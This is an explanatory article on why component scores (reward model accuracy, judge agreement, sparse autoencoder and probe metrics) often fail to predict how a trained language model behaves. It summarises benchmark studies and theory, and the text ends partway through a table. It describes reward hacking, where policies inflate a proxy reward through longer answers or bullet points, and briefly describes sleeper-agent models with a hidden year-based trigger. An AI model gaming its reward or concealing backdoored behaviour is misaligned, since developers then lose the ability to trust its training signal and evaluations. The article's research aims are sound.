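# When component-level metrics fail to predict the alignment of the assembled system

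## Parts of an AI system, how each is scored, and what the score is meant to predict

AI developers build systems such as chatbots out of parts, and usually test each part separately. A *component metric* is a part's score on such a test, which doesn't involve running the whole system. The *outcome* is how the assembled system behaves, such as whether a chatbot tells its users the truth or whether a safety monitor stops a request for help with a cyberattack. Developers want systems whose behaviour matches human intentions, a property called *alignment*, and they treat component metrics as early evidence of it. This evidence is sometimes good, but sometimes a part does well on its own test and the system still behaves badly.

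Researchers have studied this problem mainly in four kinds of parts: reward models and judges, which grade a language model's answers, and sparse autoencoders and probes, which work on the numbers inside the model. It is easiest to see what each is for by following a language model from its first training to its release.

### From preference data to a reward

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on human-written example answers, which teaches it to follow instructions, but this method has limits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that good examples are expensive and that qualities such as politeness or harmlessness can rarely be captured by a single correct answer. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

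Developers collect comparisons between answers. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and 1,500 people in 75 countries. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. The record consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$.

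A *reward model* is a model that learns from many such records to give any answer a number, its reward $r(x,y)$. Developers typically take a pretrained language model, remove its final layer and put in one that produces a single number. They then assume that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

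This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. When the gap between two rewards is zero, people are expected to prefer each answer half the time. When the gap is 2, they are expected to prefer the higher-scoring answer about 88 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The formula uses only the gap, so a reward has meaning only relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt, and adding 5 to all of them would change nothing.

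Human comparisons cost money, but a language model can make the comparisons instead. A *judge* is a language model that developers prompt or train to grade another model's answers, often against written criteria. In Constitutional AI, a method that Liu and colleagues describe, an AI evaluator picks the better of two answers, and its choices replace human labels. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a guide to using such judges, lists their main functions as data labelling, training and evaluation.

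### Training the policy

The language model in training is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing actions. Here the actions are answers. Developers adjust the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

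The outer average runs over the training prompts $x$. Inside it, the first term is the average reward of the answers $y$ that the policy generates for a prompt. The second term is a penalty for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the model as it stood after fine-tuning on human-written answers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift as the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on answers that the reference model would seldom give. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

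Developers include the penalty because the reward is a stand-in for what people want. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) distinguishes the *proxy reward*, which the reward model produces, from the *ground truth reward*, an unknown quantity that reflects what people actually want. Training raises the proxy reward, and developers hope the ground truth reward rises with it. *Reward hacking* is when the policy raises the proxy reward without doing what that reward was meant to measure.

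How far training leans on the reward model depends heavily on $\lambda$. For each prompt, the policy that maximises the objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and their rewards differ by 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the best policy gives the higher-reward answer about 2.7 times as often as the other. With $\lambda = 0.1$, that ratio rises to about 22,000. A small error in the reward model can therefore be harmless in one training run and determine the policy's behaviour in another.

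In practice nobody computes this optimum directly. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) repeats a cycle in which the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy slightly towards the higher-scoring ones. Some pipelines omit the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on the comparisons, and for mathematics and code a program can often check the answers instead.

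### Selection, evaluation and release

A reward model can also improve answers without further training. In *best-of-N selection*, the policy generates $N$ answers to one prompt and the system returns the one with the highest reward. *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, describes this as their second use, at inference time, mostly in reasoning tasks such as code and mathematics.

People then evaluate the finished policy by reading its answers or comparing them with another model's answers to the same prompts. Liu and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard but note that it is expensive and hard to scale, so many benchmarks rely partly or wholly on judges. A judge may therefore supply labels used in training a policy and later score the result, in which case the same bias can affect both training and evaluation.

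After release, developers monitor what users ask for and what the model does. They do this partly by reading the model's text and partly by examining its internal state.

### Reading and editing activations

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers for every token of text, called the token's *activations*. Layers pass information forward mainly through the *residual stream*. Researchers can copy activations at a chosen layer, analyse them, or change them before the next layer uses them. They assume, as a working hypothesis, that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. An activation that extends further along a concept's direction then represents that concept more strongly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, describes the assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

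A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) tries to find such directions without anyone naming the concepts in advance. It attaches to one place in the model, such as the residual stream after a given layer. An encoder turns the activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$ in which most entries are zero, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat h$ from the few entries that remain. Each entry is a *latent*, which researchers hope will match one concept. The dictionary of latents is large: Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, cite SAEs for the model Llama-3.1-8B with 8 and 32 times as many latents as the activation has numbers. The basic version learns by minimising

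$$\|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \alpha \|z\|_1$$

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of latents, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

A *probe* is a simpler device. It is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on labelled examples to detect one property from the activations, such as whether a statement is true or a request is malicious. A linear probe multiplies each activation value by a learned weight and sums the results. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the probe classifies the property as present. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's use of probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are attractive because they use activations the language model computes anyway, so they add very little computation.

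*Steering* changes behaviour by editing activations while the model runs. Researchers usually add a multiple of a chosen direction $v$ to the activation $h$, giving $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ now sets the strength of the edit. The direction may come from a probe's weights, an SAE latent, or the difference between two average activations. For example, the average activation on prompts that the model refuses, minus the average on prompts that it answers, gives a direction for refusal.

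### The usual scores

A reward model gives each answer a score, called a *reward*. A benchmark scores the reward model itself by its *accuracy*, which is the share of ranked answer sets, often pairs, in which the model scores the preferred answer highest. Under the definition Razin and colleagues use, a pair counts as correct when the reward model puts the two answers in the same order as the ground truth does, however small the difference between their rewards.

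The usual score for a judge is its agreement with people, given either as a percentage or as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If two graders agree on a share $p_o$ of cases and would agree on a share $p_e$ by chance, kappa is $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports 86.7 per cent agreement between its judge and human annotators, with a kappa of 0.71. People also disagree with each other, so the natural comparison is with pairs of human annotators, who reached 88.9 per cent and 0.76.

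SAE researchers commonly report *explained variance*, the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction preserves, and the average number of latents active at once. Shu and colleagues class these as structural metrics, as opposed to functional metrics, which test whether the SAE is useful. Researchers score probes by their accuracy on labelled examples, or by how often they flag harmless cases (false positives) and miss harmful ones (false negatives).

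| Part | What it does | Usual score | Outcome the score is taken to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Gives an answer a number, as a target for training or selection | Accuracy on ranked answers | Quality of the trained policy, or of the answers that best-of-N selection returns |
| Judge | Grades or compares answers | Agreement or correlation with human verdicts | Sound comparisons between systems, and good results when its verdicts guide selection or training |
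| Sparse autoencoder | Rewrites an activation as a sum of a few latents | Explained variance at a given number of active latents | Latents that match the model's own concepts and help people to explain or change its behaviour |
| Probe | Reads one property from activations | Accuracy, or false positive and false negative rates | Reliable detection in real use, and a direction that controls the property through steering |

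### Why developers score parts at all

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the ultimate test of a reward model as training a policy with it and measuring how good the policy is, but calls this procedure prohibitively expensive and slow. A developer with twenty candidate reward models would need twenty training runs, each followed by a round of human evaluation. The developer can instead score each reward model on a fixed set of ranked answers, which requires no policy training.

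Whole-system tests also reveal little about causes. If a policy flatters its users, the people who compared answers may have liked flattery, the reward model may have learned the wrong lesson from sound comparisons, or $\lambda$ may have been so low that a slight preference for compliments came to dominate. The finished policy looks much the same in each case, but the repair is different. Barez and colleagues describe a similar search for causes inside the model, in which researchers compare activations before and after fine-tuning, look for SAE latents that have grown stronger, and intervene on those latents to find which ones cause misaligned behaviour.

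Tests are unlikely to catch some outcomes. Barez and colleagues discuss *sleeper agents*, models that behave normally until a trigger appears. In their example, the model is harmless when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and follows a hidden, dangerous policy when the year is 2024. An evaluator who never tries 2024 will see nothing wrong. A probe that could read the hidden policy from the activations would be useful, but its developers would have to judge it on labelled examples because they can't wait for the real event. SAEs are even harder to score because nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model really uses. As Shu and colleagues observe, researchers have to infer an SAE's quality from indirect measures.

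### Ranking, optimising and certifying

Whether a score is good enough depends on what someone means to do with it.

The least demanding use of a score is *ranking candidates*. A developer choosing the best of several reward models or SAEs needs the score only to put them in the right order. Even if the scores are far too high, the choice will still be correct as long as they are all too high by the same amount. *RewardBench 2* (2025) allows a check of this kind because it reports its accuracy scores alongside results from two actual uses of the same reward models, best-of-N selection and PPO training.

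*Optimising against the score* means using training or search to improve the score, as when a policy trains on a reward model's output or an SAE trains to reduce its own reconstruction error. This use is more demanding because the score has to stay reliable on whatever the optimisation produces. Liu and colleagues stress that a policy in training may come to favour answers that were rare or absent in the preference data, where nobody has checked the reward model. Researchers therefore distinguish *on-policy* measurements, made on answers from the policy currently in training, from measurements on a fixed collection. Best-of-N selection is a milder case because every answer still comes from the unchanged policy, but a larger $N$ makes the search more likely to find an answer that the reward model overrates.

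*Certifying* a part means declaring it good enough to rely on. Ranking parts doesn't establish this, since the best of five poor probes is still a poor probe. The score has to correspond to a known level of the outcome under the conditions of use. For example, suppose one request in 10,000 to a chatbot is a real attack, and a probe misses 10 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless requests. Among a million requests, it would catch 90 of the 100 attacks but also flag about 10,000 harmless requests. Its accuracy would be 99 per cent, lower than the 99.99 per cent of a probe that never raised an alarm.

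Chehbouni and colleagues argue that the usual final check on a judge, correlation with a reference metric, captures only one aspect of validity and leaves out the consequences of acting on the judge's scores. For policies trained on human feedback, Liu and colleagues list certifying safe deployment under uncertainty as an open problem.

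## Reward model accuracy and the quality of the trained policy

In 2024 many developers judged reward models by their accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark Nathan Lambert and colleagues released that year. Each prompt came with one better and one worse answer, so random guessing would score 50 per cent. Few people had checked whether more accurate reward models produced better policies or picked better answers in best-of-N selection.

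### Two early experiments

Because the ground truth reward is unknown for real preferences, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, built an artificial setting that had a known one. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and flipped a different share of the preference labels for each. Each of the ten then took a turn as the *gold* reward model, whose scores count as true, while the other nine served as imperfect proxies. This gave 90 gold–proxy pairs. A proxy's accuracy was its agreement with the gold model on RewardBench answers. The outcome was the share of the possible improvement that a policy achieved when it learned from the proxy:

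$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average gold reward of a policy's answers, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two policies are those optimised against the proxy and against the gold model. A value of 1 means that optimising against the proxy produced the same average gold reward as optimising against the gold model.

More accurate proxies tended to give better results. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO. But proxies of similar accuracy often led to quite different policies. Wen and colleagues also tested how well it works to pick the most accurate proxy. They gave the pick 1 point if it led to the best policy, 1/2 for the second best, 1/3 for the third, and so on. The average was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for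 PPO, so the most accurate proxy often did not lead to the best policy.

The setting is artificial in important ways. Randomly flipped labels produce random mistakes, while real preference data can teach a reward model a consistent bias, such as one toward long answers. Wen and colleagues also ran PPO without the usual KL penalty. The 90 pairs come from only ten reward models, so they are far from 90 independent tests.

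In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported experiments on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in which moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies. They trained three sizes of T5, a small language model by current standards, to write long answers to factual questions, using a training set of 3,853 questions. Separate reward models, built on a network for long texts called Longformer, scored relevance, factuality and completeness. Training these for different numbers of steps gave accuracies from 49 to 69 per cent for relevance, 64 to 77 for factuality and 44 to 70 for completeness. Moderate accuracy worked best on all three tasks and for all three sizes of T5.

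This is weak evidence that moderate accuracy is better in general. Chen and colleagues graded the finished policies with three further reward models, whose accuracies were 70, 78 and 71 per cent. These graders were hardly more accurate than the best reward model under test, and their mistakes could easily have changed the ranking. There were also many moderately accurate reward models and only one most accurate one per task, so a moderate one would often produce the top-ranked policy by chance alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that the moderate models gave more suitable rewards, but the pattern differs by task. The scores from the reward model behind the top-ranked policy varied more than the most accurate model's for relevance and completeness, but less for factuality. They acknowledge that they used one dataset and one reward model architecture.

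### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2*, published in 2025 by a team led by the Allen Institute for AI, made a much larger comparison. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. In every domain except ties, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25 per cent. The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

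About 70 per cent of the new benchmark's prompts are unpublished questions that people had typed to chatbots. Earlier benchmarks mostly borrowed prompts from the tests that developers use on finished policies, and that overlap alone could produce a correlation between reward model scores and policy scores. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the original. Scores on the two benchmarks also agreed less for other developers' reward models than for those the team had trained, which the team took as a possible sign that developers had been tuning their models to the first benchmark.

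The new score predicted the results of best-of-N selection well. The team generated 16 answers to each prompt in seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following, all with one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the best answer to each prompt. The reward models' benchmark scores and average test results had a Pearson correlation of 0.87. This figure depends on using a fairly weak policy. With stronger policies, so many of the 16 answers were right that the choice of reward model made little difference.

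The team then trained the same policy by PPO with 17 reward models and averaged its results over nine tests. It started at 54.1.

| Reward models used in PPO | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage, trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
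| Different lineage (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Same lineage, different training prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

In the first row, a 19-point gap in the reward models' benchmark scores had almost no effect on the quality of the trained policies. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.5, and it was slightly better than the policy from the reward model that scored 68.5. All nine policies scored close to 60.3, the score of an existing model trained on the same kind of preference data with direct preference optimisation.

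The third row is more worrying for anyone who picks from the top of a leaderboard. A model's *lineage* is the chain of earlier models it was trained from. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct both descend from the base model Llama 3.1 8B, but different teams fine-tuned them. The cleanest comparison is between two reward models, one built on Tulu and the other on Llama Instruct, trained with the same preference data, learning rate and number of epochs. The Llama-based one scored higher on the benchmark (72.6 to 68.0) and in best-of-16 selection (56.4 to 53.8). But the policy trained against it with PPO reached only 54.5, barely above the starting policy, while the one trained against the Tulu-based model reached 60.4. The gap remained when the team reran PPO for the Llama-based models with a weaker KL penalty.

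Training prompts also matter, though less. The two reward models in the last row had the right lineage but were trained only on Skywork, a preference dataset whose prompts differed from those in the PPO run. Their policies scored 1 to 3.5 points below the first group.

The team didn't establish why lineage matters, but they found that reward models rank answers from their own base model somewhat higher than other reward models do, which may partly explain it. They tested mismatched lineages in only one direction, with Llama-based reward models and a Tulu policy, so the effect may not be the same size for every pair of model families. They advise taking the data and settings used for a high-scoring reward model and using them to train a new one from the policy's own lineage.

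The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result depends heavily on whether the three reward models trained on flipped labels are included. It is 0.72 across all 17 reward models and −0.72 without those three. For the remaining 14, benchmark score correlates with best-of-16 result at about 0.65. Another benchmark wouldn't have helped much, because across the 17 models, RewardBench 2 scores correlate at 0.89 or more with scores on the original RewardBench, RM-Bench and both parts of the benchmark by Frick and colleagues.

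### Why selection is easier to predict than training

Best-of-N selection is nearly the same task as the benchmark. In both, the reward model scores a handful of finished answers and has to rank the best one first, so only the order of the rewards matters. Razin and colleagues proved that a reward model which ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, whatever the policy. They also proved that in training, a perfectly accurate reward model can do worse than a less accurate one, partly because training depends on how widely the rewards are spread.

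Best-of-N selection also limits the damage from a reward model's mistake. If a policy gives some answer with probability $p$, best-of-N returns it with probability at most $Np$. With $N = 16$, an answer that appears once in a million draws is returned at most 16 times in a million, however much the reward model overrates it. The KL divergence from the original policy is also bounded. Wen and colleagues use the formula $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which gives about 1.8 for 16 answers. PPO has no such built-in limit, and a slight preference for bad answers can grow from round to round unless the KL penalty or early stopping limits it.

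Wen and colleagues suggest that training on one type of prompt can also change the answers to another. In best-of-N, reward model accuracy on mathematics prompts had the strongest correlation with results in mathematics, at 0.61. Under PPO that correlation was 0.15, lower than the 0.31 for accuracy on safety prompts.

In experiments by Wen and colleagues, how well accuracy predicted policy results depended more on the quality of the test answers than on their source. Benchmark answers mostly come from models other than the policy, so the researchers rebuilt the test set with answers from the policy's own starting model. Accuracy's correlation with PPO results rose from 0.61 to 0.65, while its correlation with best-of-N results fell from 0.75 to 0.64. Accuracy predicted PPO results best when the test set paired excellent answers with middling ones, and best-of-N results best when it paired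 middling answers with poor ones. The PPO finding makes sense because PPO pushes the policy towards answers with high rewards. The reward model then has to tell good answers from very good ones, and a benchmark full of obviously wrong answers barely tests this.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved that, for a simplified policy, reward errors have little effect over a limited period of training if they concern answers that the starting policy hardly ever gives. Ordinary accuracy counts these errors as heavily as any others. Shang and colleagues designed versions of accuracy that account for how much each wrong ranking would harm training. In tests on Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these versions usually correlated better with the quality of the trained policy, but the correlation was still weak in some cases.

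The correlation in RewardBench 2 is also low because nine reward models produced policies that scored within 1.2 points of each other, and no benchmark could be expected to predict differences that small.

### Newer comparisons

Other teams have since found reward models that perform similarly until they are used to train a policy. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared three standard kinds of reward model, each with 3 billion parameters. The first learned from the share of annotators who preferred each answer, the second learned from the majority vote, and the third predicted its own uncertainty along with the reward. They used each with a 1-billion-parameter policy and graded the results with a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model. The three did about equally well in best-of-N selection, but in PPO the policies trained with the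 second and third soon got worse, which Fang and colleagues attribute to reward hacking.

The reward model that held up best of the three had the lowest accuracy on RewardBench, 71.7 per cent against 75.9 and 73.2, so RewardBench scores would not have predicted the result. The order was reversed on a test of human preferences from Frick and colleagues' benchmark, with 59.3 per cent against 57.1 and 57.7. RewardBench accuracy still had some value, since the new kind of reward model that Fang and colleagues propose scored between 78 and 82 per cent and stayed stable in PPO.

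*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied generative reward models, which write out a justification before naming the better answer. Two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, were even more closely matched, scoring within 0.6 points of each other on each of three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. Lai and colleagues used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The measured reward rose steadily in both runs, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, coding, instruction following and general ability. The average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

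Lai and colleagues then looked at the reward models' justifications for their verdicts. On one benchmark, 59 per cent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on unsound reasons, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it had bullet points, compared with 40 per cent of Qwen3-14B's. This is a plausible explanation, since a policy can learn to produce bullet points much more easily than sympathy. But the two reward models also differ in size and training, so we can't tell from one pair which difference mattered.

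*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training a family of reasoning models, also found that RewardBench scores tracked reward model quality overall, but a higher score didn't reliably lead to a better result on ArenaHard, a test of chat answers. Susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, the policy's answer length stayed much more stable, and it did best once the scoring separated substance from style.

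Some newer benchmarks target a narrower outcome to try to predict it better. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built *Personalized RewardBench* from pairs of competent answers, only one of which meets a particular user's needs. They tested six reward models on a policy with half a billion parameters. The Spearman correlation between benchmark accuracy and outcome was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. For two earlier personalised test sets, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

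Ma and colleagues overstate their result when they describe their benchmark as strongly correlated with policy quality. With only six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant by a conventional test. They report narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, but those reflect the large number of prompts and don't make up for the small number of reward models.

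In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the six reward models ranked in almost the same order for best-of-16 selection as for PPO training, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. A quick selection trial with the actual policy would have predicted the training results far better than the benchmark did. Such a trial would have failed in RewardBench 2, where the Llama-based reward models ranked highest in selection but did badly in PPO. Ma and colleagues also trained without a KL penalty, and their policies didn't level off at similar scores. Average scores after PPO ranged from 0.08 to 0.33, compared with 0.14 for the untrained policy, and two of the six policies ended up worse than they had started. With best-of-16, every reward model improved on the untrained policy.

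The best result for a benchmark so far comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. Their benchmark covers ten cultures and tests whether reward models can pick the most culturally appropriate of four answers. They trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from the same Tulu model as the RewardBench 2 team, and tested the policies on cultural knowledge and culturally appropriate answers. Accuracy on their benchmark accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variation in the policies' results ($r^2 > 0.6$), compared with less than 10 per cent for a translated version of the original RewardBench.

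Reward model accuracy can predict training results when the benchmark covers the skill the policy is meant to gain. However, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o both to help build the benchmark and to grade many of the policies' answers, so its biases may have influenced both the accuracy scores and the policy scores. A few very bad reward models can also produce a high correlation, as the RewardBench 2 figures show, but that correlation doesn't help in choosing among the good ones.

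### Is accuracy a prerequisite?

RewardBench 2 concludes that a good accuracy score is necessary for strong training but not sufficient. It is hard to dispute that accuracy isn't sufficient. In the paper's PPO experiment, the highest-scoring reward model left the policy's performance almost unchanged. Of the two reward models that Lai and colleagues found to be nearly tied, one improved the policy trained with it and the other ruined it.

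There is less evidence for the first half, and in RewardBench 2 it comes from three reward models that the team deliberately made worse. The worst, which scored 6.1, lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0, as expected of a reward model that prefers wrong answers. But the one that scored 41.4 still raised the policy's score to 56.4, the same result as a Llama-based reward model that scored 69.5. The team tested no reward models scoring between 41.4 and 49.8, so if there is a threshold in this setup, its position is unknown. The weakest of the nine successful reward models scored 49.8, about twice what guessing would give.

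The least accurate of Ma and colleagues' six reward models, InternLM2-1.8B, produced the second-best policy. The reward model scored between 49 and 59 per cent on pairs where guessing gives 50, yet the policy trained with it scored more than twice as high as the untrained one. A likely reason is that the benchmark pairs two polished answers from a much stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, while the policy in training was tiny and made cruder mistakes. A reward model may be unable to separate the polished answers and still be good at spotting the crude mistakes. If so, training requires accuracy on the kind of answers the policy actually gives, and a reward model may have that accuracy despite a low score on another model's answers.

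## Why an accurate reward model can train a poor policy

The top-scoring reward model in RewardBench 2 left its policy almost unchanged after PPO, while RRM-32B ruined the policy trained with it. These are different failures. A reward model can rank answers well and still give the policy too little to learn from, so the policy barely changes. It can also score just a few answers wrongly, and training can then lead the policy to produce those answers often.

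### Reward variance and the speed of training

Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards. For a prompt $x$ and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of answer pairs, Razin and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{acc}(r) = \Pr_{\{y,y'\}\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{sign}\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big) = \mathrm{sign}\big(r_G(x,y)-r_G(x,y')\big)\Big]$$

where $r$ is the reward model and $r_G$ is the ground truth reward.

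In training, the size of the gap between two rewards matters a great deal. PPO belongs to a family of algorithms called policy gradient methods, which make an answer more likely the further its reward lies above the average. If all the answers that the policy usually gives have nearly the same reward, there is almost nothing to adjust. *Reward variance* measures this spread:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

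Here $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward of the policy's answers to the prompt $x$. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because an answer the policy hardly ever gives contributes very little to the variance.

Razin and colleagues proved that low variance makes training slow. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time that training needs to raise the average reward on a prompt by an amount $\gamma$. Then

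$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; C\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL coefficient, the maximum answer length and the network's sensitivity to its parameters. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises by a factor of 10. The bound applies both to the reward model's own reward and to the ground truth reward, and accuracy doesn't enter into it.

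The proof starts from an earlier result about language models that turn their internal scores (logits) into probabilities with a function called softmax. For these models, the gradient of the average reward shrinks towards zero as the reward variance does. That alone doesn't guarantee slow training, since a small gradient could grow quickly. Razin and colleagues showed that the higher derivatives are small too, so the policy can't leave the flat region quickly.

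The bound guarantees slow progress when reward variance is low, but it doesn't guarantee fast progress when variance is high. *MMR1* (2025), a report on training models to reason about images and text, gives a partial converse. For a basic policy gradient algorithm without a KL penalty, the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to the reward variance on that prompt.

Razin and colleagues' second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long to raise the ground truth reward by $\gamma$. Another reward model gets almost every pair wrong but achieves the same increase in time at most on the order of $1/\pi_0(y^*)$, where $y^*$ is some sufficiently good answer. The accurate model is slow because it gives the likely answers almost identical rewards, though it orders them correctly. The inaccurate model gives $y^*$ a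 high reward and misorders everything else. Its time bound is still very long if the starting policy produces $y^*$ only once in a million attempts.

The full version of the theorem covers almost any pair of accuracy values, so at nearly every level of accuracy some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly. The theorem therefore does not imply that accuracy is harmful.

### An example with three answers

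Three possible answers to a prompt, A, B and C, are enough to show the effect. Suppose one reward model orders every pair correctly, while another gets two of the three pairs right but wrongly ranks B above C.

| Answer | Probability at the start | True reward | Model one | Model two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Suppose the policy has one trainable logit per answer and there is no KL penalty. Gradient ascent then changes the logit of answer $i$ at the rate $p_i(r_i-\bar r)$, where $p_i$ is the answer's probability and $r_i$ its reward. Writing $g_i$ for the true reward and $\bar g$ for its average, the average true reward changes at the rate

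$$\frac{d\bar g}{dt} = \sum_i p_i^2\,(g_i-\bar g)(r_i-\bar r)$$

The average true reward starts at 0.205. It initially rises by about 0.0009 per unit of time under model one and about 0.056 under model two, which is about 60 times faster. Both reward models use the full range from 0 to 1, but the variance is 0.0098 for model one and 0.236 for model two. Model one's variance is low because it gives its only large reward to an answer that the policy produces 1% of the time. The policy produces A or B the other 99% of the time, and model one's rewards for those two answers differ by only 0.01.

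Solving the equations over time shows that training with model two raises the average true reward to about 0.45 by time 8, when training with model one has hardly moved it from 0.21. But with model two the policy eventually learns to answer B, and the true reward levels off near 0.5. With model one the policy learns to answer C, so the true reward catches up at around time 70 and continues rising towards 1. Which model gives the better policy therefore depends on when the developer stops training. Training on the true reward itself would initially raise it at a rate of 0.028, half the rate with model two.

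Multiplying model one's rewards by a large number increases their variance, but it also enlarges the noise in the gradient, which the training algorithm estimates from a sample of answers. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling didn't change their results. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO, compares several answers to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward and divides by their standard deviation. In a group containing only A and B, model one and model two would then produce identical updates. This would solve model one's problem here, because its gap of 0.01 favours the better answer, but in a real reward model a gap that small may be mostly error.

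Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, tried to raise the reward variance without changing the order of the answers. For each group of answers, their method finds new rewards with the largest possible variance, keeping the same average and the same upper and lower limits. The top answers always get the maximum, the bottom answers get the minimum, and any in between share a single value. GRPO trained considerably faster with these rewards. However, the method preserves the order only loosely, because answers that used to have different rewards can now tie. Razin and colleagues count a tie between answers of unequal quality as an error, so by their definition this adjustment can speed up training while lowering accuracy.

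### Tests on language models

To check the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy with reward models that differed in both variance and accuracy. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, served as the ground truth. They trained five of the reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the ground truth rewards for different answers while keeping the answers in the same order. Before comparing variances, they put all the rewards on the same scale.

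| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
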